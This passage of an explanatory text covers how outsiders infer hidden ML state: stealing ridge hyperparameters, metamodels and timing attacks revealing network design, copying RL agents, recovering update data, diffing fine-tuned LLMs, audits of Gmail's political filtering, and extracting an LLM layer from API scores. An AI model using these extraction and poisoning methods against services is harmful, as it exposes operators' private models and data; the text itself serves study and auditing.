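$$-\sum_i x_i(y_i - wx_i) + \lambda w = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\sum_i x_i(y_i - wx_i)}{w}$$

Suppose that the training data are $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = (2, 3)$, and the fitted weight is 4/3. The prediction errors are then $2 - 4/3 = 2/3$ and $3 - 8/3 = 1/3$. The numerator is $1 \times 2/3 + 2 \times 1/3 = 4/3$, and dividing by the weight gives $\lambda = 1$. (Wang and Gong leave out both halves, which doubles every term in the equation and gives the same $\lambda$.)

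A model with many weights provides one equation for each of them, all with the same unknown. Wang and Gong combine the equations by least squares:

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{a^{\top}b}{a^{\top}a}$$

Here $b$ lists the derivatives of the error term and $a$ those of the penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$.

They tested this on six public data sets with values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1,000. For regression models, the estimates were off by less than one part in 10,000. A continuous number has no natural chance level, but a blind guess within that range could be wrong by a factor of a million.

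This accuracy depends on how much the attacker already knows: every training example with its label, the algorithm, and the exact weights. The model must also have reached the minimum. In the one-weight example, the formula reduces to $\lambda = 8/w - 5$, which makes it easy to see what happens when one of these conditions fails:

| What goes wrong | Estimate of $\lambda$ (true value 1) |
|---|---|
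| Nothing | 1.00 |
| The attacker sees the weight rounded to 1.3 | 1.15 |
| Training stopped early, at a weight of 1.2 | 1.67 |
| The attacker thinks the second label is 4 instead of 3 | 2.50 |

An attacker who guesses the wrong algorithm may not notice the mistake. *Lasso* regression uses the penalty $\lambda|w|$ instead of the ridge penalty, and with $\lambda = 4/3$ it also produces a weight of 4/3. The two methods give different weights only when new data arrive. After a third example with $x = 1$ and $y = -7$, ridge regression gives a weight of 1/7 and lasso gives zero. Wang and Gong acknowledged that their attack fails if the algorithm is unknown, and that two algorithms can sometimes produce the same model. With many weights, an attacker who assumes the wrong algorithm will usually notice, because no single $\lambda$ will satisfy all the equations.

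Customers of a service that trains models are outsiders who do have the training data. Amazon's service named the algorithm but kept the weights and $\lambda$ hidden. Wang and Gong trained a model there on 3% of their data, used Tramèr and colleagues' method to copy its weights with 200 queries, and calculated $\lambda$. They then trained on all the data with that value, skipping the expensive search for a good setting. This cost \$0.16 instead of \$1.02, and the accuracy was within 1% of the more expensive model's. Training on a 15% sample cost about the same as their approach but lost about 5% in accuracy.

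This method is poorly suited to large language models because outsiders rarely have the training data and developers usually stop training before the error reaches a minimum.

An outsider who doesn't have the training data can sometimes supply it. If they plant a word that nobody else uses, such as "zorvex", they know every training message that affects its score. Suppose the SpamBayes constant $k$ were secret. If the word scores 0.5 before the filter has seen it and 0.845 after one spam message, then $(0.5k + 1)/(k + 1) = 0.845$, which gives $k = 0.45$. This works only if the outsider can see the word's score and the filter trains on the planted message.

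### Training attributes from a network's responses

An outsider with neither the data nor the weights can compare the target with networks whose training is known. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) describes training 10,000 networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks varied in twelve attributes, including the *optimiser* (the formula that turns errors into changes to the weights), the *batch size* (how many examples the network processes before each change), the number of layers and the portion of the data used for training. The researchers discarded networks below 98% accuracy and added groups of similar networks that answer jointly, for a total of 11,282 models.

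Oh and colleagues then trained a second network, the *metamodel*, to predict the attributes from a model's responses to 100 images, with ten probabilities for each image. They trained it on 5,000 of the models and tested it on 1,000 others. They also let the metamodel's training process design the 100 images, so that the responses would reveal more about the attributes.

| Attribute | Chance | Scores, ordinary images | Scores, designed images | Labels, ordinary images |
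|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser (3 options) | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 36.1% |
| Batch size (3 options) | 33.3% | 50.4% | 54.3% | 35.3% |
| Number of convolutional layers (3 options) | 33.3% | 67.1% | 80.3% | 38.9% |
| Portion of the training data (7 options) | 14.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 34.9% | 73.4% | 80.1% | 39.5% |

The metamodel predicted the optimiser far better than chance and the batch size moderately better when it was given scores. It did hardly better than chance on either when it was given only the labels for ordinary images. Accurate digit classifiers nearly always assign the same label to such an image, so the label gives little information about how they differ.

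A specially designed image can make a network's label reveal more about the network. Oh et al. made one that networks tend to label "1" if they contain a pooling layer, which condenses the image, and "0" if they don't. A single query gave the right answer 94.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same technique identified the optimiser only 45.7% of the time and the batch size 37.0%, so it reveals more about the architecture than about the update rule.

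These results also depend on the target being similar to the networks in the comparison set. In one test, that set contained only networks trained with two of the optimisers and batches of 64 or 128, while the targets used the third optimiser and batches of 256. Oh and colleagues did not score the metamodel on optimiser or batch size, because it had no examples of the right answers. On the other attributes, it kept 64% of its usual advantage over chance with ordinary images and 70% with designed ones. A metamodel can choose only from a fixed list of answers, so it would label a newly invented optimiser as one of the old ones.

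*DREAM* (2023) criticises another requirement, that the comparison networks be trained on the same data as the target, which outsiders can seldom obtain. It proposes a metamodel that also works for targets trained on other kinds of data. The metamodel looks for patterns in the responses that stay the same across kinds of data. A later version, *DREAM* (2024), still needs the target's probabilities.

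Training time also limits the method. The digit networks took about five minutes each to train, for a total of 40 days on one graphics processor. If each network took a day, the same experiment would take 27 years. For larger image classifiers, Oh and colleagues therefore used 19 existing networks from five families and predicted only each network's family, not how it had been trained. They were right 90.4% of the time with 100 queries, against 20% by chance.

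Knowing the target's family helped evasion modestly. Images altered to fool several families at once fooled the target 82.2% of the time, compared with 85.7% for images aimed at the predicted family.

### Network depth from response time

A service that returns only labels still takes time to produce them. Each layer of a neural network has to wait for the one before it, so deeper networks tend to be slower. Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018), in *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, timed 100 networks on one processor and fitted several models that predict the number of layers from the response time. The best, a random forest, had a typical error of about two layers. The researchers then tried it and the runner-up on three more networks:

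| True number of layers | Response time | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.036 s | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 11 | 0.107 s | 10.15 | 10.02 |
| 13 | 0.186 s | 12.8 | 12.6 |

Duddu and colleagues report that all the estimates are correct, but that is true only because they rounded every one up. With ordinary rounding, the random forest gets two of the three right and the boosted trees get one. They don't report the accuracy expected from guessing, and three networks are too few to establish a success rate.

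The time depends on a network's width as well as its depth. When Duddu and colleagues measured it, a wide version of a 16-layer network took 0.86 seconds and a narrow version of a 19-layer one took 0.55. The attacker needs the same type of processor as the target, and has to take new measurements for each kind of input because larger images take longer. Over the internet, the attacker would also have to subtract a variable network delay. Duddu and colleagues gave a formula for this but tested only a local model. A service that runs on undisclosed chips and processes many users' requests together would be even harder to time.

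### Which algorithm trained an agent

A program that acts repeatedly gives an outsider longer stretches of behaviour to study. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack for copying game-playing agents, neural networks that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. The attack first identifies the algorithm that trained the original agent, because imitation worked much better when it used the same algorithm.

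Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who can run a trained agent in its normal environment and see each situation and the action the agent chooses, but not the probabilities of the actions. For each of two games, they trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms and recorded 50 sequences of actions from every agent. They then trained a classifier to identify the algorithm from up to 200 consecutive actions. One of the games they tested it on was Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. Random guessing would identify the correct algorithm 20% of the time.

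| Algorithm | Standard settings | Twice as much training | One extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99% | 83% | 65% |
| DQN | 95% | 88% | 96% |
| A2C | 82% | 71% | 72% |
| ACKTR | 82% | 87% | 66% |
| ACER | 54% | 71% | 59% |
| Average | 82.4% | 80% | 71.6% |

DQN stands out because it estimates the value of each action, while the other four learn a policy directly and use a value estimate to guide the learning. The classifier did better in the video game Pong, which has six possible actions instead of two.

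The figures in the first column of the table probably overstate the classifier's performance. Chen and colleagues divided the sequences at random between training and test sets, so sequences from the same agent could end up in both, and the classifier may have learned to recognise individual agents. The other two columns are more reliable because Chen and colleagues trained new agents for those tests. The classifier has the same limitation as Oh and colleagues' metamodel, in that it would assign an agent trained by a sixth algorithm to one of the five it was trained to identify.

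All of these agents had finished learning. A language model can also learn during an interaction, from the history in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Training produces the update rule it uses to do this, and nobody has written that rule down. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compares the behaviour of one such model, a small transformer, with that of candidate algorithms. The candidates may often agree in ordinary runs, so the researchers first search for histories after which the candidates would act differently. The "zorvex" test for spam filters works the same way.

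The comparison is guaranteed to identify a single closest candidate if the distance between every pair of candidates is more than twice the model's distance from the nearest one. For example, if every pair differs by at least 0.3 on these histories, measured as an average distance between their action probabilities, and the model is within 0.1 of one candidate, then it must be at least 0.2 from all the others. The comparison shows which candidate best describes the model's actions, but not which algorithm the model runs internally. That may be enough to predict the model's next action in similar situations, but this method cannot identify a rule that is not on the list.

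### What the latest update contained

In SpamBayes, an outsider can infer an update directly from a planted word's score. Updates to a neural network are harder to infer because one new example slightly changes the responses to many inputs, and there is no simple formula for working backwards from those changes to the example.

In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) trained a network to infer the new data used in a model update from the change in the model's scores. The attacker sends the same 100 inputs to the target before and after an update and subtracts one set of scores from the other. To create training examples for the network, the attacker trains a local model of the same design on similar data, then makes 10,000 updated copies of it, each with different new data. Salem and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 updated versions of the target.

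When the update consisted of a single example, the attack identified its label as follows:

| Data | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 96% | 10% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 68% | 10% |
| Visits to places in New York, from Instagram | 97% | 29% |

The attack could also produce a rough picture of the new example. For CIFAR-10, the picture's error was less than half that of a random photograph with the right label.

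The attack worked less well on larger updates. When the target had trained on 100 new photographs, the attack identified the most common label 29% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. The task was difficult partly because Salem and colleagues drew the photographs at random from ten equally common classes, so the most common label typically led the next by only one or two photographs. An operator whose new data are heavily skewed towards one class might reveal more.

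These attacks depend less on the attacker's assumptions than Wang and Gong's does. Training the local model on data from Los Angeles instead of New York lowered accuracy on single examples from 97% to 89%. Using a local model with fewer layers and neurons than the target reduced the performance of all the attacks by less than 2%. Adding random noise to the target's scores cut accuracy on single CIFAR-10 photographs by 17%, but didn't protect the 100-photograph updates from reconstruction.

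The size of the update matters more. An attack trained on updates of ten examples did much worse on updates of 100. Salem and colleagues did not test larger updates, or updates that mix new data with old, as many operators do when they retrain. The attacker must also have queried the model before the update.

### Language models: the topic shows, the method may not

The nearest equivalent for large language models is working out how someone has *fine-tuned* one, meaning trained a finished "base" model further on a smaller dataset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations, or internal signals, of the base and fine-tuned models as they process the same text. After fine-tuning on a narrow subject, the average difference points to words from that subject. The method requires access to both models' internals, and the trace weakens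 when the developer mixes unrelated text into the fine-tuning data.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a stronger signal with less access. Their method uses only *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. It has three steps:

1. Run both versions on ordinary web text and subtract the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's.
2. At each position in the text, note the tokens whose logits have risen most.
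3. Count how often each token appears in these lists.

A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text unrelated to food. The word may still be too unlikely to appear in the model's output, so someone reading only the output could miss the change.

The method found more relevant tokens than the activation method even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. An AI agent given the tokens was also better at describing what the fine-tuning was about. Such open-ended answers have no chance level, so the main comparison is with the activation method. In models with deliberately added hidden biases, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to more than a third of the biases without looking for specific ones.

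The logits could also separate two topics. One model had learned false facts about both baking and comments in Python code, and grouping tokens whose logits rose together gave one cluster for each topic. A third cluster consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the artificial training documents, so the logits also reflected some of the data's format.

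Comparing two versions of a large language model can thus reveal at least the subject of the new data. This is less detailed than what Salem and colleagues recovered. The method also requires the full logits of both versions, which commercial services rarely provide, and both versions must divide text into the same tokens.

Recovering the training method is harder even for someone who holds the weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) examines how weights change when small versions of two language models, Qwen and SmolLM2, undergo different kinds of training. One kind is *instruction tuning*, which teaches a model to respond to requests, and the others continue ordinary training on Wikipedia text or on code. The measure is *stable rank*, which is low when the change is concentrated in a few directions:

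| Training | Qwen | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Code | 0.094 | 0.034 |

For Qwen, the differences are too small to distinguish from zero. For SmolLM2, they are clearer, but instruction tuning falls between the other two, so this measure does not identify it, though another might. The directions of the change depended more on the data. In both models, runs on the same kind of data with different random starting points produced partly overlapping directions.

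## What tests of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo revealed

The rules and state of the Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo Mail spam filters are private, so outsiders cannot check their inferences against the filter itself, as researchers can in the laboratory. Anyone can still get label access by opening a free account and seeing whether a message lands in the inbox or the spam folder. Most published tests looked for political bias, but they also give some idea of what an outsider can infer about a large commercial filter.

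### Untouched accounts and the shared state

*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes a test during the 2020 US election campaign. The researchers opened 102 new accounts, 34 with each service, and signed each one up for mail from 236 candidates: Joe Biden, Donald Trump, 78 candidates for the Senate and 156 for the House. From July to November the accounts received 318,108 emails, about 3,100 each. At each service, the researchers left 22 accounts untouched and used the other 12 to see how the filter would respond when they read the mail or moved it between folders.

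The untouched accounts gave the filters no feedback, so they come closest to showing each filter's state by itself. In these accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of the Republican candidates' mail to spam and 8.2% of the Democratic candidates'. Outlook sent more of the Democratic mail to spam, 95.8% compared with 75.4% of the Republican mail. Yahoo also sent more of the Democratic mail to spam, by 14.2 percentage points.

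Gmail's spam rate was about 59 percentage points higher for Republican emails than for Democratic ones, which made a Republican email more than eight times as likely to go to spam. People often misquote this gap. Phillips and Brandl, for example, wrote on a site that reviews email tools that Gmail was 59.3% more likely to send a Republican email to spam than a Democratic one.

The researchers registered 22 accounts at each service, varying the ages and genders and using names common in different ethnic groups. They found that none of these differences affected the filtering, and the accounts at each service gave similar results. The filtering decisions must therefore have come mostly from state that all new accounts share, which an outsider can sample with their own account.

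Gmail also sent a growing share of Republican mail to spam as the election approached, while the Democratic share stayed below 15%. It tended to send a larger share of a party's mail to spam in weeks when that party sent more mail (the correlation was 0.44 for Republicans and 0.45 for Democrats). There was hardly any such relationship in Outlook, and in Yahoo the correlation was positive for Democrats and negative for Republicans.

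The Gmail trend may have arisen because the filter learned from complaints about the large volume of campaign mail, or because the emails themselves changed. The October appeals differed from those sent in July, so an unchanged filter might still have blocked more of them. An outsider could separate the two explanations by sending an identical message every week, but Iqbal and colleagues could not do this because the campaigns wrote the mail.

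### Comparing like with like

The same lack of control complicates the comparison between the parties. Republican and Democratic campaigns send different emails, so a filter might treat them differently because of their length, links or subjects. To allow for this, Iqbal and colleagues used *propensity score matching*, a statistical method for finding comparable cases when an experiment is impossible.

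They first fitted a logistic model that predicts an email's party from its measured properties:

$$e_i = \Pr(Z_i = 1 \mid X_{i1},\dots,X_{iK})$$

For Gmail, $Z_i$ is 1 if email $i$ came from a Republican, and the $X$s are properties such as the number of words, links, images and capitalised words. The result, $e_i$, is the email's propensity score. If a Republican email scores 0.62, an email with its properties has a 62% chance of being Republican. The method pairs that Republican email with the Democratic email whose score is nearest, say 0.61, or discards it if no score is close enough. The matched emails from the two parties have similar measured properties on average, so those properties should no longer explain much of any difference in how often each party's emails go to spam.

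The researchers paired emails in this way seven times, once using ten properties of form and once for each of six groups of topics, which they measured by counting typical words. Gmail's gap between the parties remained every time. It shrank most for emails about campaigns and political issues, but stayed above 40 points. Gmail had sent nearly all the Republican mail about Senator Lindsey Graham, South Carolina and the "radical left" to spam, and the Democrats had sent few emails on those topics to pair with it.

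Iqbal and colleagues concluded that the sender's political affiliation appears to play some role, because emails alike in every measured way were filtered differently depending on the party. But matching accounts only for what the researchers measured, so the finding is weaker than it sounds. They left out the sender's mail server, reasoning that both parties used some of the world's largest mailing companies and that a filter was unlikely to block mail for that reason. Yet each party sent over 80% of its mail through four companies, and only two of those companies were the same for both. A filter may also track the reputation of the sender's own domain. The researchers counted the links in each email but did not account for where they led, which turned out to matter in 2025.

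The researchers also could not see what other users did. They acknowledged that the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam. If Republican campaigns drew more complaints, or wrote to more people who had never signed up, a filter with no information about parties could produce the same gap. Adding more untouched accounts would not solve this identifiability problem, because they would not reveal how other users had responded to the mail.

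An earlier test suggests that a sender's party is at best a crude guide to how Gmail sorts political email. The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, spent four months tracking how Gmail sorted political email sent to a single account. Gmail put 63% of Pete Buttigieg's emails in the primary inbox, but sent over 90% of those from Bernie Sanders and Amy Klobuchar, his rivals for the Democratic presidential nomination, to the promotions tab. One account is weak evidence, and sorting into tabs is a different decision from blocking spam, but such large differences within one party suggest that the sorting depends on the sender or the content.

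Three Republican committees soon used the audit in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (RNC, NRSC and NRCC, 2022), which argued that the filtering was an illegal contribution to Democrats. Google (2022) replied that the allegations rested solely on a "limited, flawed academic study". The technology blog Techdirt objected that the study had not accounted for differences in tone, style and content. That objection is only partly fair, since the matching covered much of the style and content. The lack of information about senders and spam complaints is a more serious gap.

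### What the filters did with corrections

The remaining accounts provide evidence about the update rule. At each service, the researchers divided 12 accounts into three groups of four. In the first group, they read every email once a day, including those in the spam folder. In the second, they moved everything in the inbox to spam, and in the third, they moved everything in spam to the inbox. They moved the emails five times, once every five days from 13 September.

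Reading had almost no effect at any of the three services. Moving mail had a large effect in Gmail:

| Gmail accounts | Republican mail sent to spam | Democratic mail sent to spam | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched (22 accounts) | 67.6% | 8.2% | 59.4 |
| After moves from inbox to spam (4 accounts) | 83.9% | 54.2% | 29.7 |
| After moves from spam to inbox (4 accounts) | 5.34% | 0% | 5.34 |

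Gmail started to let more mail through after the first round of moves from spam to inbox. Its filter therefore has a personal part that learns from a user's corrections within days, as well as a part shared by all accounts. Testing a message on a new account reveals only the shared part. A Republican fundraising email would probably go to spam on a new account, but it would probably reach the inbox of a user who has been moving such mail out of spam. In Armiento's hoax, A could have tested the planted words on a new account at C's mail service and still guessed wrong about how C's filter would treat them.

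The comparison with untouched accounts matters because the shared part of the filter was changing at the same time. Subtracting the percentages in the table suggests that moving mail to spam raised the Republican figure by 16 points. Iqbal and colleagues report an increase of 11 points, probably because they measured it against the untouched accounts over the same weeks, when Gmail was blocking more Republican mail anyway.

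Outlook barely responded when the researchers moved messages from spam to the inbox. After five rounds, the share of mail it sent to spam had fallen by only 5 percentage points for Democrats and 8.3 for Republicans. Outlook had plenty of room to block less mail, though it had little room to block more when messages were moved from the inbox to spam. It may give such corrections little weight, need more of them, or learn from them on a slower schedule than the test allowed for. Yahoo hardly changed when the researchers moved mail out of spam. When they moved mail into spam, it blocked more from both parties, and the larger increase for Republicans almost closed the gap between the parties.

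Each group had only four accounts. Each account received thousands of emails, but the emails came from the same campaigns and often had the same text, so they provide much less evidence than thousands of independent tests would. This hardly matters for Gmail, because the untouched accounts differed little from one another and a fall from 67.6% to 5.34% is far outside that range. I would not rely much on changes of 5 or 8 points in Outlook.

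The design also doesn't show what Gmail learned. A user who moves a message out of spam may be teaching the filter to trust that sender, to accept that kind of wording, or to block less mail overall. Because the researchers moved all the mail in a folder, each explanation predicts the same result. They could have distinguished these explanations by adding a new candidate's mailing list after the moves, much as a made-up word distinguished the two training rules in the two-filter experiment. If Gmail had only learned to trust particular senders, it would have filtered the new candidate's mail as it did in an untouched account.

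In 2022 a Google spokesperson said, as The Post Millennial reported, that "political affiliation has absolutely no bearing on mail classifications in Gmail", and that the classifications adjust to users' preferences and actions. The experiment confirmed that adjustment within each user's own mailbox, but Google's statement is ambiguous about whether one user's actions also affect other users' mail. If they do, complaints from some voters could have caused the gap in the untouched accounts. The audit did not measure the size of any such effect.

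### Changing one thing at a time

An outsider who can write the test messages can send two versions that differ in only one way and compare the verdicts, so they don't need matching.

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, reports a small test in *Spam filters are efficient and uncontroversial. Until you look at them*. It sent a few hundred emails to ten new inboxes at Gmail, Yahoo, Outlook, the German service GMX and the French service LaPoste. Outlook sent a Nigerian student's internship application to spam, but delivered the same email once the testers removed the word "Nigeria". It also sent a description of a sex education programme to spam until they removed every instance of "sex". An excerpt from a Joe Biden speech on student debt went to spam too, while a similar email without the words "loan", "investment" and "billion" got through.

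These results show which word caused the filter's decision on a particular message, but not how much weight the filter gives that word. "Nigeria" might not change how it classifies a letter from an old friend. As in Lowd and Meek's experiments, a single word changes the classification only when the message is already close to the threshold.

The testers could not identify any trigger words at the other four services, but those filters may still respond to words. The test messages may have been too far from the threshold, or the services may have relied more on the sender's reputation, which was the same for both versions of a message.

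AlgorithmWatch thought Outlook's filter had probably learned to associate "Nigeria" with spam from its training data, rather than following a rule written by an engineer. Microsoft declined to comment and does not share those data. AlgorithmWatch found a possible parallel in the public mail collection of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter. In that collection, 59 of the 1,397 spam messages came from Nigerians, and none of the legitimate messages did. If the word "Nigeria" appeared in those 59 messages and no others, SpamBayes would give it a score of 0.996 after training on the collection. This makes the explanation plausible for Outlook but does not show that it is correct.

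### The WinRed link

In the summer of 2025, the political consultancy Targeted Victory used the same technique on Gmail. The firm, whose clients include the Republican senators' campaign committee, sent two fundraising emails that were identical except for the donation link. One linked to WinRed, which processes donations to Republicans, and the other to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. According to the conservative site Townhall, Gmail put a warning on the WinRed version and sent it to spam, but delivered the ActBlue version to the inbox.

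Targeted Victory had raised the problem with Google on 30 June. PJ Media's *Google Accused of Sending GOP Fundraisers Directly to Spam* (2025), citing a memo by the consultancy, says that Google first blamed "local settings". On 22 July its support team acknowledged in an email that Gmail was treating WinRed links as suspicious. The consultancy also reported the same behaviour in other firms' campaigns and personal accounts, which makes a fault in its own network unlikely. Everyone quoted so far had an interest in the outcome, but Google's support team confirmed the central observation.

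So the link swap did what five months of campaign mail could not do. It ruled out the wording, the length and the sender, and found the part of the message that changed the verdict. It could not reveal why Gmail distrusted that link. Suppose one person believes that Gmail penalises Republican sites, and another that it follows a blocklist on which WinRed happens to appear. Both would have predicted the result. Two further links would have separated them:

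| Link in an otherwise identical email | If Gmail penalises Republican sites | If Gmail follows the blocklist |
|---|---|---|
| WinRed, on the blocklist | warning | warning |
| ActBlue, not on the blocklist | inbox | inbox |
| A Republican site that is not on the blocklist | warning | inbox |
| A non-political site that is on the blocklist | inbox | warning |

The consultancy's test covered only the first two rows. To design the other two, a tester has to suspect that a blocklist is involved and know what is on it, so not knowing part of the layout limits what they can infer about the state.

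### Partisanship or reputation

On 28 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote to Google's chief executive with an accusation that went well beyond the test. The letter (FTC, 2025) said that, according to recent reporting, Gmail routinely blocked messages from Republicans but not similar ones from Democrats. It said Google might be breaking the law against unfair or deceptive practices if it was doing this "to achieve political objectives". Ferguson argued that people expect to hear from the candidates they have chosen to follow, and that a filter that quietly prevents this may harm them.

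As evidence, the letter cited press coverage of Targeted Victory's memo, a comment from two Republican committees, the Republican National Committee's lawsuit against Google, and a leaked video of Google executives reacting to Trump's election in 2016. The press coverage is good evidence that Gmail treated the two links differently. The video may be evidence of the executives' sympathies, but it does not connect those sympathies to the filter.

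Krebs on Security (2025), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, offered another explanation. Two companies that monitor spam told Krebs that mail with WinRed links was reaching far more *spam traps* than ActBlue's. A spam trap is an address that nobody uses to sign up for anything, so a sender who writes to it has probably bought a list, harvested addresses from the internet or failed to remove dead ones. Blocklists treat such mail as a sign of bad practice, regardless of its content.

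One of the companies was SURBL, a Dutch firm that runs a blocklist of domains that appear in spam and had marked some of WinRed's domains as a risk. Its chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, said the firm did not care whether mail was political. He said WinRed asked why it was on the list, showed no interest in the likely causes, and answered only that SURBL was interfering in US elections. WinRed, however, says the blocklists Google used had labeled Republican content as "pro-Trump political warmongering", and its chief executive called Google's reliance on foreign companies "foreign interference, plain and simple".

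The spam-trap evidence is useful but has gaps. Krebs describes a graph from the other company, the Estonian firm Koli-Lõks, as showing a nearly fourfold increase in WinRed's hits in the last week of July. Buzzetti, in *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*, instead reads the graph as showing four times *ActBlue's* rate. Google had already confirmed the warnings by that week, so those hits can't have caused them, although Dijkxhoorn said that WinRed had consistently been the more aggressive sender. Hit counts also depend on volume, so a platform that sends four times as much mail from equally good lists would get about four times as many hits.

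(Krebs also dismisses the 2022 audit as a "debunked" study by political consultants. Iqbal and the three co-authors were computer scientists at North Carolina State University, and the dispute is over what explains their figures.)

SURBL did turn out to be part of Gmail's filter. emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire*, an opinion piece that takes SURBL's side, reports that SURBL removed WinRed from its list on 20 August. On 15 September a Google spokesperson announced that Gmail had stopped using SURBL's data. Studying Google's own learning algorithm therefore couldn't have revealed all of the state that decided what happened to these emails. Part of it belonged to SURBL, which updated it from mail sent to addresses that the senders didn't know were traps.

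The announcement confirms that Gmail used the list, but not that the list alone caused the warnings, since Gmail combines many signals. If the list alone was responsible and Gmail was still using SURBL's data when WinRed came off it, the warnings should have stopped soon after 20 August. Repeating the link swap that week would have been a simple test, and more informative than most of the argument that followed.

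Townhall's *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement* (2026) reports that a group called Inbox.GOP reviewed more than 12,000 campaign emails and found that Gmail still sent significantly more Republican than Democratic ones to spam. If so, SURBL was not the whole explanation. But comparing the parties' ordinary mail, as the 2020 audit also did, can't distinguish a filter that penalizes Republican emails for their politics from one that has recorded more complaints about them.

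I think there is strong evidence of unequal treatment but only weak evidence of partisan intent. Spam traps are a plausible cause of the warnings on WinRed links, though nobody has shown publicly how much of the gap they explain.

### How many donations did the filter cost?

Buzzetti, the president of a conservative group called the Bull Moose Project, puts the damage at 142,000 donations in the title of the op-ed. A donation that never happened leaves no record, so a figure like this has to come from a calculation along these lines:

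$$\text{donations lost} = M \times (d_{\text{inbox}} - d_{\text{spam}}) \times (1 - r)$$

$M$ is the number of messages that the filter diverted, $d_{\text{inbox}}$ and $d_{\text{spam}}$ are the donations per message in each folder, and $r$ is the share of the missing donors who gave anyway, perhaps through the next day's email. Suppose a filter diverts 100 million messages, and messages bring in one donation per 1,000 in the inbox and one per 10,000 in the spam folder. The loss is then 90,000 donations if $r$ is zero and 45,000 if $r$ is one half.

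Outsiders can see how the filter sorts mail sent to their own accounts, but they can't measure its effect on donations because those accounts never donate. Campaigns know who donated, but the people whose mail reaches the inbox are not a random sample. Gmail adapts to its users, so recipients who have moved a campaign's mail out of spam are more likely both to get the next message in their inbox and to donate. Applying their donation rate to everyone else would exaggerate the loss. Donations can also fall for reasons other than filtering. Techdirt suggested in 2022 that Republican complaints about Gmail might be partly due to donations that were already dropping. The 142,000 figure is unreliable without a comparison that deals with these problems, such as sending the same appeal, with and without the suspect link, to randomly chosen groups of supporters.

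Buzzetti's main argument doesn't depend on it, however. In the op-ed, Buzzetti accepts that the filtering may be legitimate in practice but objects that four mailbox providers, accountable to nobody, decide whether a donation link reaches a supporter.

### A published threshold for political senders

In August 2026 Google announced a programme that lets candidates, parties and political committees bypass Gmail's spam filter more easily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails*. The programme began on 8 September. Participants must register the domain they send from, meet security requirements and keep the percentage of their emails that users mark as spam below 0.3%. Google had tried a similar programme in 2022 and dropped it after some months.

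By then the Federal Election Commission had dismissed the complaint against Gmail, and a federal judge had dismissed the Republican National Committee's lawsuit, calling its claims "pure speculation". A Republican official nevertheless welcomed the programme as a chance to fix years of unfair treatment. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, called it a concession to a false story about bias and predicted a flood of unwanted mail. Google said it would connect people with the emails they want to receive.

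The programme makes part of a private rule public. A committee that sends 100,000 emails now knows that 300 complaints are too many. The programme also confirms that complaints from some users can affect what others receive, at least for these senders, which the 2020 audit could only suggest. A year earlier, a reader of Krebs on Security had wondered whether people could sign up for mail from a campaign they disliked and mark it as spam to get it blocked for others. That would be a form of poisoning, and how well it would work depends on whether Google discounts such complaints, which outsiders can't tell from the published threshold.

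The Republican strategist Amanda Elliott thought the programme might show whether emails went to spam because of their sender's party or because of "a subpar email program". It could help, because all committees that qualify have met the same limit on complaints. But committees choose whether to apply, and those with the worst mailing lists can't qualify. Anyone repeating the audit now will need to record which senders have enrolled, because two similar emails to the same untouched account may no longer go through the same filter.

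## What outsiders have measured in language-model services

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their language models through an *API*, a programming interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. Besides the model's weights, the state behind a service may include a hidden prompt added to every request, stored calculations reused from recent requests and, in consumer assistants, facts about each user. Outsiders can't see any of this directly. But a language model scores every possible next token before choosing one, and some APIs return a few of those scores. Outsiders have used them to recover one layer of commercial models and to detect when a model changes.

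### One layer from the scores

Just before it picks a token, a language model has condensed the prompt into a list of numbers, the *hidden vector* $h$. The length of this list is the model's *width*, $d$. The final layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the scores:

$$z = Wh$$

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while widths are usually a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently. A toy model with five words and a width of two makes this visible:

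| Word | Row of $W$ | Prompt A, $h=(1,2)$ | Prompt B, $h=(3,1)$ | Prompt C, $h=(2,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| no | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| never | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| always | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

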